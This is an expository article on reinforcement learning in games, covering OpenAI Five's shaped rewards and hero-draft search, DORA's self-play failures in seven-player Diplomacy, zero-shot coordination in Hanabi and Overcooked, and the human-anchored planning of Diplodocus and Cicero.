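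| Horizon | γ | Weight of a reward ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | 4% |
| 6 minutes | 0.9996 | 19% |
| 14 minutes | 0.99984 | 49% |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 85% |

With a three-minute horizon, a win 45 minutes away has less than a millionth of its full weight, so for most of a game a program learns almost entirely from the shaped rewards. A short horizon is usable because these rewards are frequent.

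A short horizon helps by keeping more of the later events, many of them due to luck, out of the estimate of each action. OpenAI started with a one-minute horizon and lengthened it as the program improved. To test the effect, Berner and colleagues took a skilled version trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with various longer ones. Its win rate against the starting version rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives a final γ of 1 − 1/6300, which works out to a horizon of 14 minutes.

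OpenAI Five trained on short pieces of games, each 256 decisions or 34 seconds long, and relied on its value function to estimate the rewards that came later. Suppose a good move leads to the fall of a tower two minutes later. At first, training on the piece in which the tower falls raises the value estimates for the situations just before it. The previous piece ends in one of those situations, so its last value estimate is now high, and the credit moves back another 34 seconds. After enough games, it reaches the original move. Accurate values spread backwards through the betting rounds in ReBeL in a similar way. OpenAI Five had no search to guide, but it still needed a value function to learn over long horizons.

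Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected games this long to require hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program first picks a subgoal and then the actions to reach it. OpenAI Five chose only individual actions. Raiman and colleagues looked for plans inside it by training small networks to predict events from its memory. These networks often correctly predicted which building a hero would attack 30 to 90 seconds later, and they could predict further ahead as OpenAI Five's training went on. Raiman and colleagues interpret this as planning. The result is suggestive, but the memory also contains where everyone is and how strong they are, and a good spectator could guess many attacks from that alone.

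### Was the shaping necessary?

Berner and colleagues also trained a small version with a one-hour horizon and no reward except for winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. The win-only version reached 155, while OpenAI's hand-scripted bot, which could beat beginners but not experienced amateurs, scored about 100. The developers were surprised that the win-only version learned the game at all, though it needed far more games than a version with the shaped reward. It played the opening badly and was better at coordinating fights near the end, where its actions were closest to its only reward.

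OpenAI had seen much the same in the one-on-one game. A program rewarded only for winning trained about ten times more slowly, stalled for a while partway through training, and reached a semi-professional level with a rating of 70. The best program with a shaped reward was rated 90.

Neither experiment shows how strong a program rewarded only for winning would have become with OpenAI Five's full resources. The version that beat the world champions had a TrueSkill rating of 254, about 100 points above the win-only program. Berner and colleagues describe the extra rewards as important for successful training.

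The best newer evidence comes from Straka and colleagues, whose superhuman Generals.io program learned only from wins and losses. A version trained with a shaped reward was stronger, but its lead shrank from 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training to 90 after 48. The program couldn't start learning on the normal map, however, because random play almost never captures the enemy base. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the two bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart as the program improved. Like reward shaping, this takes human help, but it changes the starting position rather than the reward.

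An earlier Generals.io program by two of the same researchers relied on expert replays, shaped rewards and a population of opponents, but only reached the top 25. The newer program did better without any of these. Its simulator was also about 78 times as fast on the same processor, and fast simulation makes it easier to do without frequent rewards. Dota 2 games are far longer and slower to simulate. The evidence so far suggests that shaping mainly saves training time, but at Dota's scale that saving may have determined whether OpenAI could afford the project.

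*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Tencent's program for Honor of Kings, a game much like Dota 2. Like OpenAI Five, the program used shaped rewards. Its developers sorted them into five groups, including farming, damage and attacks on buildings, with a separate value estimate for each. With shaping still in place, the program won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals.

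### How much human knowledge the reward carried

People who knew Dota 2 well designed the reward. OpenAI's team chose the weights at the start of the project, mostly from figures that players watch, and later made only minor changes. The scripted item purchases contained more human knowledge, and the random variations on them in training drew on what people usually buy. Berner and colleagues say they used data from human games only here.

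The reward weights still gave OpenAI Five much less human knowledge than AlphaStar got from human replays. They specify that gold and towers are worth having, but not how to get them. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safest part of the map to take over the enemy's safest part. The commentator William Lee, known as Blitz, said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. The program also gave support heroes a lot of early gold, which human teams usually don't do.

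At least one reward that had seemed necessary turned out not to be. Players can delay their own creeps by walking in front of them, which is called creep blocking. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach this to its one-on-one program. Later, an employee went on holiday and left a two-on-two version training, and it learned creep blocking without such a reward.

Not all of the designers' additions helped. At one stage, the five heroes stayed together on one of the map's three main paths, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources on the other two. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero a path and penalizing it for leaving. A later test showed that this had made little difference.

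### Choosing heroes by predicted win rate

OpenAI used a learned value to guide search in only one part of Dota 2, the hero draft. Before a match, the two teams take turns picking heroes, and no hero can appear twice. OpenAI Five trained with random line-ups, so it never learned to make these picks.

In June 2018, OpenAI added an output to the network that predicted the probability of winning, at first only to make the program's forecast visible. This was in effect another value function, but without shaped rewards or discounting. According to OpenAI's (2018) report on a match that August, the team realized that the prediction on the first frame of a game could be used to compare the two line-ups, and in a week they built a tool for picking heroes.

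With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, few enough to compute a prediction for each. The tool then worked backwards from the finished line-ups with minimax, which assumes that each side makes the best pick for itself. Suppose OpenAI Five has a choice between two heroes. If it picks the first, the opponent's possible replies leave it with a 48% or 60% chance of winning. If it picks the second, they leave it with 52% or 55%. Minimax picks the second hero because its worst case is 52%, compared with 48% for the first.

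A chess-style search works for the hero draft because the teams pick in turn and can see each other's picks. Information is hidden only once the match starts, and the predictor's estimates already average over that.

In the three games of August 5, once the heroes had been selected, the tool gave OpenAI Five a 95% chance of winning the first game and a 76.2% chance of winning the second, and it won both. The audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes for the third game and deliberately chose badly. The tool predicted a 2.9% chance of winning, and OpenAI Five lost. Three games are too few to show whether the percentages were accurate. The network had learned to predict them from games in which both sides played like OpenAI Five, but humans use some heroes quite differently. In the first game against the world champions, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the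 humans' first pick, which may partly reflect how badly OpenAI Five itself would have played that hero.

Listing every line-up becomes impractical with more heroes. The 40 heroes in the Honor of Kings program allow 213,610,453,056 line-ups, so Tencent's researchers switched to Monte Carlo tree search, with one network to predict the winner from a finished line-up and another to estimate the value of an unfinished one. *Which Heroes to Pick?* (2020) develops the same approach for pools of around 100 heroes. This way of selecting heroes is close to AlphaZero's search, though the match itself was still played without search.

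### Surgery

Dota 2's publisher changes the game often, and OpenAI kept adding items, observations and actions. Starting again after each change would have taken too long, so the team carried the trained network over with a method it called surgery. The rule was that the new network should at first behave exactly like the old one:

π_new(*o*) = π_old(*o*) for every observation *o*

When OpenAI added a timer to the program's input, for example, it set the weights attached to the timer to zero. The timer had no effect at first, and training could raise the weights if the timer proved useful. New actions and rules inevitably change play, so OpenAI usually introduced them in a small share of training games and then slowly raised the share.

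OpenAI performed this surgery more than 20 times in ten months. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) estimates that training from scratch after each of 20 major changes would have taken 40 months. One change, to a new version of the game, came eight days before the match with the world champions. However, a network that OpenAI later trained from scratch on the final setup became clearly stronger than the one modified by surgery.

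### From two losses to the world champions

Berner and colleagues list the main matches against strong human teams from August 2018 onwards:

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| August 23, 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 |
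| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

The two losses in late August came at The International, the game's world championship. A third party had chosen the line-ups, so OpenAI Five could not use its selection tool. OpenAI had also just removed an unusual rule that gave every hero its own indestructible courier. Those couriers had delivered a steady supply of healing items, which let the heroes attack almost without pause. The program had less than a week to adapt to a single courier that enemies could kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the team did not believe the new rule caused the losses, and attributes them to too little training, bugs and the remaining scripted parts. OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes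 of both games. Versions from early in training had relied on winning big fights early and could not recover well once they fell behind.

The final version of OpenAI Five won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International. After beating OG, OpenAI attributed this improvement to eight times more training computation, and said the project had needed scale rather than new algorithms. But the team also doubled the size of the network's memory three days after the second loss, and added new observations and actions over the following months, according to Berner and colleagues' log.

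A 2–0 result is weak evidence by itself, since a team no better than OG would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. The 12 straight wins from October on are much stronger evidence. In five of those games the teams used preset or identical line-ups, so OpenAI Five's advantage did not come only from picking heroes well. But all 12 games were restricted Dota, in which professionals who normally choose from more than 100 heroes had to use the few that the program had been trained on. OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25 before the final, but after several weeks of training the program played the new heroes only at about the level of the top 5% of players. OpenAI then let the public play against the 17-hero version for four days, and the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games.

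## Diplomacy from scratch: why self-play alone fails when interests overlap

Copies of one network controlled all five of OpenAI Five's heroes, so each hero had to cooperate only with partners trained exactly as it was. But Diplomacy players have to cooperate with rivals who learned the game separately. In 2021, Facebook AI researchers trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full seven-player game, it did poorly alongside programs that had learned from human games, and even worse alongside copies of DORA from a second training run.

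### Seven players and a matching problem

Each Diplomacy player runs a European power on a map of 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centers. Everyone starts with three or four units, and a player who controls 18 centers wins. If the remaining players agree to a draw, a common scoring system gives each a share of the win proportional to the square of their center count. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would score 66%, 23% and 11%.

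All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring location, help carry an army across water or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Equal forces block each other, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a defender, but an attacker with one supporting unit can dislodge a defender that has none. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced DORA, reports that a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn.

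In the full game, players negotiate between turns. The no-press version has no messages, so they can communicate only through their moves.

Suppose a French army in Burgundy and a German army in the Ruhr both border Belgium, where an English army stands alone. France can attack with German support, or Germany can attack with French support, and either plan succeeds. If both attack, both fail for lack of support, and if both offer support, nobody attacks. Without messages, each has to guess which plan the other will follow.

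The final scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum for the seven players taken together. But France and Germany can both gain at England's expense, so their interests partly overlap. (Poker's rules forbid such teamwork.)

### Drive left or drive right

A shared rule, such as driving on the right, can solve this kind of matching problem. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behavior that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate.

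In a simple coordination game, two drivers each choose a side of the road. Both earn 1 point if they choose the same side and nothing if they don't. If a program that drives on the left with probability *p* plays a copy of itself, going left earns *p* on average and going right earns 1 − *p*. Training therefore raises *p* to 1 if it happens to start slightly above one half, and lowers it to 0 if it starts slightly below.

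Either way, the program gets a perfect score against its own copy. But two separately trained programs choose the same side only half the time, so they average 0.5. If a game requires ten such choices to all match, the two programs succeed once in 1,024 games.

More training doesn't help, because each run has already reached an equilibrium with the best possible score. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can take their policies from different equilibria without losing anything, but in the driving game they can't. This is a simpler form of the equilibrium selection problem from six-player poker.

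Self-play can also settle on an equilibrium that people refuse to play. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. As Singh explains in *Subgame Purrrfection*, perfectly rational players who care only about money would agree on the smallest possible offer, but real people also care about fairness.

Suppose two copies of a program divide $10 in whole dollars. The responder learns to accept $1 rather than get nothing, so the proposer learns to offer $1 and keep $9. If the program then makes that offer to a person who rejects anything below $3, it earns nothing, although an offer of $3 would have earned it $7. A proposer who offers $5 and a responder who rejects anything less are also in equilibrium, but self-play tends to eliminate that refusal because the responder does better by accepting whenever the proposer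 tries a low offer.

### How DORA learns

DORA has a policy network that proposes sets of orders and a value network that estimates each player's final score from the position on the board. In training, it controls every player and repeats these steps on each turn:

1. The policy network samples 250 sets of orders for each player, and DORA keeps the 50 most likely.
2. DORA runs 256 iterations of regret matching, the rule used in counterfactual regret minimization, on a one-turn game in which the players choose among these candidates. The value network supplies the payoffs by evaluating the positions that would follow.
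3. DORA draws its orders from the resulting approximate equilibrium, or occasionally picks a random candidate in order to explore.
4. The policy network learns to propose the equilibrium's orders more often, and the value network learns to predict its average payoff.

The value update is

*V*(*s*) ← (1 − α)*V*(*s*) + α[*r*(*s*) + γ Σ_a σ(*a*)*V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))]

Here σ(*a*) is the equilibrium probability that the players give the orders *a*, *f*(*s*, *a*) is the position that follows, *r* is any reward received, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. DORA's value network, like ReBeL's, learns largely from its own estimates, which in DORA are of positions one turn later. But DORA doesn't need ranges, because the orders are the only hidden information and the players reveal them every turn.

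Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version of this method reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. That version uses a table instead of networks and considers every legal set of orders as a candidate. The proof doesn't extend to seven players.

The policy network can't learn to use orders that never become candidates. In one game against a person, an earlier version of the program played France and had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austria's supply centers. Austria had more than four million valid sets of orders, and only two of them could dislodge the army and cut off its escape to the east. The program considered neither and rated its position too highly. Human players quickly found the right orders.

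DORA handles this with double oracle. It computes an equilibrium among the candidates, looks for a set of orders that does better against that equilibrium, adds it to the candidates and repeats. Testing all the possible orders would take too long, so DORA creates 1,000 variations on the best candidates. It makes each variation by picking a location at random and changing the orders of the player's units around it. Double oracle with these variations raised DORA's rating in the two-player game from 927 to 1,023 Elo. Testing completely random sets of orders instead raised it only to 956.

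### Strong with two players

The two-player version, France against Austria, uses the full map and the same rules, so the number of possible orders is still enormous. But it is purely competitive, so there are no alliances to coordinate.

Five people played 26 games against DORA. All ranked in the top 29 for this version on the website webDiplomacy, including the player ranked first. They could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 78% after a correction for luck in its random choices. Its training used no human games or shaped rewards.

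A program trained to exploit DORA beat it in about 90% of their games. But DORA's results against people show that self-play can handle Diplomacy's huge number of possible orders.

### One among six

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA from scratch on the seven-player game. They tested it by putting one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another. If all the players were equally good, each would average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%.

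The main comparison was with SearchBot, which learned from human games and searches one turn ahead. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021) report that SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of human players in anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website. There was also a human-initialized version of DORA, which started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained policy network to propose orders during self-play.

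| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-initialized version | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-initialized version | 0.5% |
| DORA | Human-initialized version | 2.2% |
| Human-initialized version | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

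If only strength mattered, the better of two programs would score above 14.3% when it played alone against six copies of the other. The human-initialized version does so alone against six SearchBots. But when DORA and SearchBot meet, whichever is alone scores below 14.3%. SearchBot does even worse among six DORAs than DORA does among six SearchBots, so DORA can't simply be the weaker program.

The two DORA runs are the clearest example. They differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other, apparently because they had learned different conventions. An order to support an attack has no effect unless it exactly matches the attack, so a small difference in habits can ruin a plan that would have helped both players.

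More self-play also made the human-initialized version a worse partner. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play could also change the proposals, the score was 20.5% after 100,000 updates. Training apparently moved the program away from the human habits it started with.

Lack of skill probably explains part of DORA's low score among SearchBots. A version trained without double oracle scored 3.5% against them, and a short period of further training with double oracle raised this to 8.0%. The opponents in these tests were also programs that had learned from people, rather than people. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude only that self-play from scratch "may be insufficient" for superhuman play in the seven-player game.

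In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) make the general argument more strongly, saying that where cooperation matters, self-play would not guarantee good results with people even with unlimited computing. In their clearest example, programs that could send each other free-form messages and learned only from self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

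### Hanabi and other-play

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, so a low score can have several causes. In the card game Hanabi, all players share one score, which makes failures of coordination easier to see. Players see everyone's cards except their own and try to build five colored stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which identifies all the cards of one color or number in another player's hand, and three wrong plays end the game.

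A hint can mean more than it literally states if the players agree on a code. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that programs develop such codes through self-play. In one pair of separately trained programs, the first used a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second interpreted it as "play your second card".

Cross-play tests pair programs from separate training runs. In these tests, programs trained with a leading self-play method averaged 2.52 points, compared with 23.97 when they played with their own copies.

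Their remedy, other-play, removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. During training, each program plays with a copy of itself that sees the game with its labels shuffled. In Hanabi the colors are interchangeable, so the copy might see red cards as blue and blue cards as green. The program learns the policy that maximizes

E_φ[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where *J* is the expected score, φ is a random relabeling, and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. A code that uses red to mean "play" no longer works, because the partner may see a different color.

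Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separate runs settle on different ones, so agents from two runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-play treats the nine levers as interchangeable and chooses the tenth, which always earns 0.9.

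In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play. Training the programs instead to predict whether each of their cards was playable raised it to 17.65, and the two changes together raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with a self-play program and one with an other-play program. They averaged 9.15 points with the self-play program and 15.75 with the other-play program. Even the higher average was far below what the other-play program scored with its own copy.

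Other-play must be told which labels are interchangeable, and it can't remove codes that don't depend on them. One program still used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, which was harder still, other-play programs averaged 23.98 points in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with a program that imitated human players. Off-belief learning first trains programs to take past actions only at face value, which prevents secret codes. It scored higher than other-play with the imitation program.

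Other-play also can't help in the driving game. Left and right are mirror images, so after shuffling, every policy scores 0.5. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also argues that removing arbitrary conventions can leave programs with nothing to coordinate on. It proposes letting each partner see what the other is paying attention to, so they can agree on a choice during the game.

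Even a high cross-play score may overstate how well a program works with strangers. Programs from the same code may share habits that another team's version would not have. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore proposes testing each method across different implementations as well.

### Unfamiliar partners in the kitchen

Another approach is to keep the conventions but train agents with many kinds of partner. Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a small kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they serve.

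In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained programs by self-play and paired them with a model that imitated recorded human games. The programs did far worse with this model than with copies of themselves. A program trained with the same model did much better, so the model's mistakes don't explain the whole drop.

"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" argues that an opponent's unexpected mistake helps a program in a zero-sum game, but a partner's mistake hurts it when they share the reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play programs usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. They kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people gave up.

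In a study with 60 people, a program trained with a model of human play did better than the self-play programs in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play programs' habits.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues got good results without human games with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 programs separately by self-play, so that the programs could develop different conventions. They saved a version of each program before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. A new program then learned to work with all 96 versions. Because those partners never changed, the new program had to adapt to them.

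When paired with a model of human play, the new program and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the program had trained with just the finished partners and not the unskilled ones. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than both self-play and a program trained with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. But the human data covered only five games per kitchen, and half of it went into a separate model for testing. The result therefore shows that varied partners can be better than a little human data, but it doesn't show that they can replace a lot of it.

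Variety among training partners also helps only if it includes what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who insists on making tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup scores better. Self-play partners all learn to make onion soup, so a program trained with them spoils the person's plan. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead searches for partners with different conventions. In its user study, people scored slightly higher with the resulting program than with an expert human partner.

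Training with a varied group of programs doesn't always work, though. When Hu and colleagues tried this in Hanabi, cross-play scores stayed low. Writing about Diplomacy in 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues said that methods without human data had worked in simplified settings but had not become competitive with people in large collaborative games.

### Conventions learned from text

Language models offer a newer way to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write game-playing programs and improve them using only feedback from self-play. These programs achieved the best cross-play results so far on a harder version of Overcooked and on the card game Yokai.

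People can agree on Hanabi conventions beforehand without ever practising together. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave the coding agents a plain-language description of human players' conventions. With this description, the agents' programs scored higher when paired with a bot called Will-Hanabi than the other methods in the comparison did.

The method doesn't need recordings of people playing together, but it does use human knowledge, because language models learn from human writing. But this shared background doesn't always lead models to the same conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.2 assigned roles in incompatible ways in a game where two players have to cross a narrow bridge.

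### Beyond board games

Noam Brown, who worked on DORA and later moved to OpenAI, has applied the same argument to language models. In a June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said the team first treated Diplomacy like poker and tried to compute an equilibrium policy, but this didn't work. He compared the problem to continuing to speak English at a table where everyone else is speaking French.

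Brown also said that many people see self-play as the next step towards superintelligence, because AlphaGo's successors became superhuman that way. But it is unclear what self-play should aim for outside two-player zero-sum games. In mathematics, for example, a model rewarded for setting problems that another can't solve might set 30-digit multiplications, which are difficult but teach nothing useful. In a Berkeley lecture that October, Brown suggested that the real goal may often be the best response to a population of players instead of an equilibrium, according to the notes in *Lecture 06* (2025).

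*SPIRAL* partly avoids the problem by keeping the games zero-sum and testing whether the skills carry over to other tasks. Language models trained by self-play on games such as tic-tac-toe and a tiny version of poker improved by up to 10% across eight reasoning benchmarks. These models had already learned human language, so they didn't need to develop one through self-play.

Self-play can also work when interests overlap, as when drivers all want to avoid a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, a 2025 paper by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discussed in Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play*, used it to train self-driving programs in a simulator. But a road map already gives the direction of each lane, so the programs don't have to choose which side of the road to drive on.

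## Diplodocus and Cicero: planning kept close to human play

Through self-play, DORA learned conventions that its partners did not share. In 2022 the same company, by then called Meta, kept DORA's training loop but added a penalty for departing from human play. The resulting programs were Diplodocus, which plays Diplomacy without messages, and Cicero, which negotiates in English.

### A price on unusual moves

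A network trained to imitate human games picks up human conventions, but it usually plays worse than the people it imitates. Searching for better moves makes it stronger and less human. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a compromise called piKL. Each player chooses the policy π that maximizes

E[*Q*(*a*)] − λ KL(π, τ)

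Here *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from action *a*, τ is the human-imitation policy (the "anchor"), KL measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets the price of that distance. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) must be the same for every action. Therefore

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Suppose people choose one action, worth 0, 90% of the time and another, worth 1, 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27, so the probabilities become 77% and 23%. With λ = 0.1, the second weight is about 2,200, and the probability of the second action rises above 99.9%.

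AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty, mainly to help it explore, whereas the penalty in piKL is meant to help a program fit in with other players. *Q* depends on what the others do, so piKL computes everyone's policies together over many iterations. In the driving game, suppose people drive on the right 90% of the time. With λ = 0.1, two copies that start from the human policy almost always end up on the right, and so would two programs from separate training runs. Driving on the left would still be an equilibrium at that λ, but the search doesn't reach it because it starts from the human policy.

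### Expecting others to be more human

Using a single λ assumes that all players stay equally close to typical human play. Diplodocus instead uses DiL-piKL, a variant in which each player draws a new λ from a distribution on every iteration. After the first turn, the four possible values are equally likely.

Diplodocus measures scores as shares of a win, from 0 to 1. If the less popular of the two actions above is worth 0.01 more than the other, the formula gives:

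| λ | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 23% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | practically 100% |

Diplodocus therefore predicts that another player will choose the better action about 59% of the time. It uses λ = 0.0001 for its own final choice, so it would almost certainly choose the better action.

The two settings differ because the best way to play with people is to respond well to them, which isn't the same as playing like a typical person. The others also don't know that one player is unusually strong. When Diplodocus predicts their moves, it therefore draws its own λ from the same distribution, as if it were just another member of the population. (On the first turn it uses larger values, which gives it more varied and more human openings.)

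For comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called BRBot with a simpler approach, computing a best response to the imitation policy. Imitation networks make bad blunders more often than people do, and a best response learns to exploit those blunders.

Diplodocus's training used DORA's loop with DiL-piKL in place of regret matching and kept the human anchor fixed throughout. The value network learned to predict how a game would turn out if everyone continued to play well but in a recognizably human way. Diplodocus got stronger during training while still predicting human orders well, whereas programs trained without the penalty for departing from the anchor became worse at predicting them.

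### The no-press tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The players knew that a program was present but not which player it was, and the organizers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. Two versions of Diplodocus took part, trained with different values of λ. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including programs, who played at least five games, and the ranges are one standard error:

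| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

An average participant would score 14.3%, so both versions of Diplodocus were strong, but the results can't show that either was better than the best people. The evidence that Diplodocus-High was better than DORA is much stronger, with a lead of 14 points and a standard error of about 5. DORA scored close to the average in a field that included beginners.

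BRBot's 23% suggests that much of the improvement came from training against a model of people. The additional benefit of DiL-piKL is clearer in a mixed population of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of one point.

Diplodocus stayed close to human play but still used some unfamiliar strategies. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra recalls a game as Austria in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered one of Austria's home centers early. Players often treat this as an act of war, yet Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position. Three experts reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

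### Cicero's messages start from planned moves

In the full game, Cicero also has to persuade people to cooperate. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text, then trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.

Such a model can produce plausible messages that are unrelated to a good plan. The team therefore gave it an extra input called an intent, which lists planned orders for the sender and the recipient. If the intent has Cicero moving to Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write a request for that support.

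The human games had no record of intents, so another model had to infer them from the conversations. The orders that players gave would have been poor labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely they made a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" on the next turn. The team also added artificial messages in which both players confirmed their orders, so that the model would infer what they had just agreed. In a small hand-labelled test, the inferred intents contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

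Experts then judged messages written for 126 game situations. With intents, 93% of the messages were consistent with the program's plan. Without intents or information about the board, 76% were.

During play, the sender's half of the intent is what Cicero currently plans to do that turn. For the recipient's half, Cicero picks the orders that would help it most from those the recipient seems likely to accept.

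### Predicting players from the board and their messages

Cicero's anchor policy takes the conversation into account as well as the board, so a promise changes the moves Cicero predicts for a player. piKL then adjusts those predictions for what the player would gain by breaking the promise, and Cicero has no separate lie detector during play.

Suppose England promises to retreat, and the anchor policy gives a 90% chance of a retreat and a 10% chance of an attack. If attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.2 and λ is 0.1, piKL raises the predicted chance of an attack to 45%.

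Conversations are private, so Cicero runs this calculation separately with each of the other six players. Otherwise it might predict that France would respond to a plan that only Austria had heard. It then combines the predictions and chooses the orders that maximize its expected score plus a small bonus for fitting its conversations. It updates its plans whenever it sends or receives a message.

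In one test position, Cicero played France and had proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat and moved its own forces away. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and prepared for one. When England agreed but asked Cicero to abandon two important positions, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place.

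### A value function trained without conversation

Cicero compares possible orders using a value network that estimates every player's final score from the position after the current turn. Human games alone were a weak basis for training the network, because they supplied only about 100,000 final results and a game's result is a very noisy measure of how good a position was halfway through. The team therefore used self-play, but without messages, because simulating conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

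A program that leaves out messages can underestimate how well players coordinate. Suppose France and Germany have privately agreed that Germany will support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich, and an outsider can't tell which. If the program predicts each player separately, with a 50% chance of each destination, it will calculate that their orders match only half the time, when in reality they would almost always match.

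The anchor for self-play was therefore a joint policy, which gives probabilities for combinations of all seven players' orders. It had learned from human games which orders tend to go together. Although its input included no messages, it captured much of the coordination that messages had produced.

On each turn of self-play, the program estimated the values of possible orders and shifted the joint policy towards better orders, with a penalty for moving away from the human anchor. The policy network learned from the improved policy, and the value network learned from the estimated values one turn later. This is close to AlphaZero's training loop, except for the human anchor and the source of the value targets.

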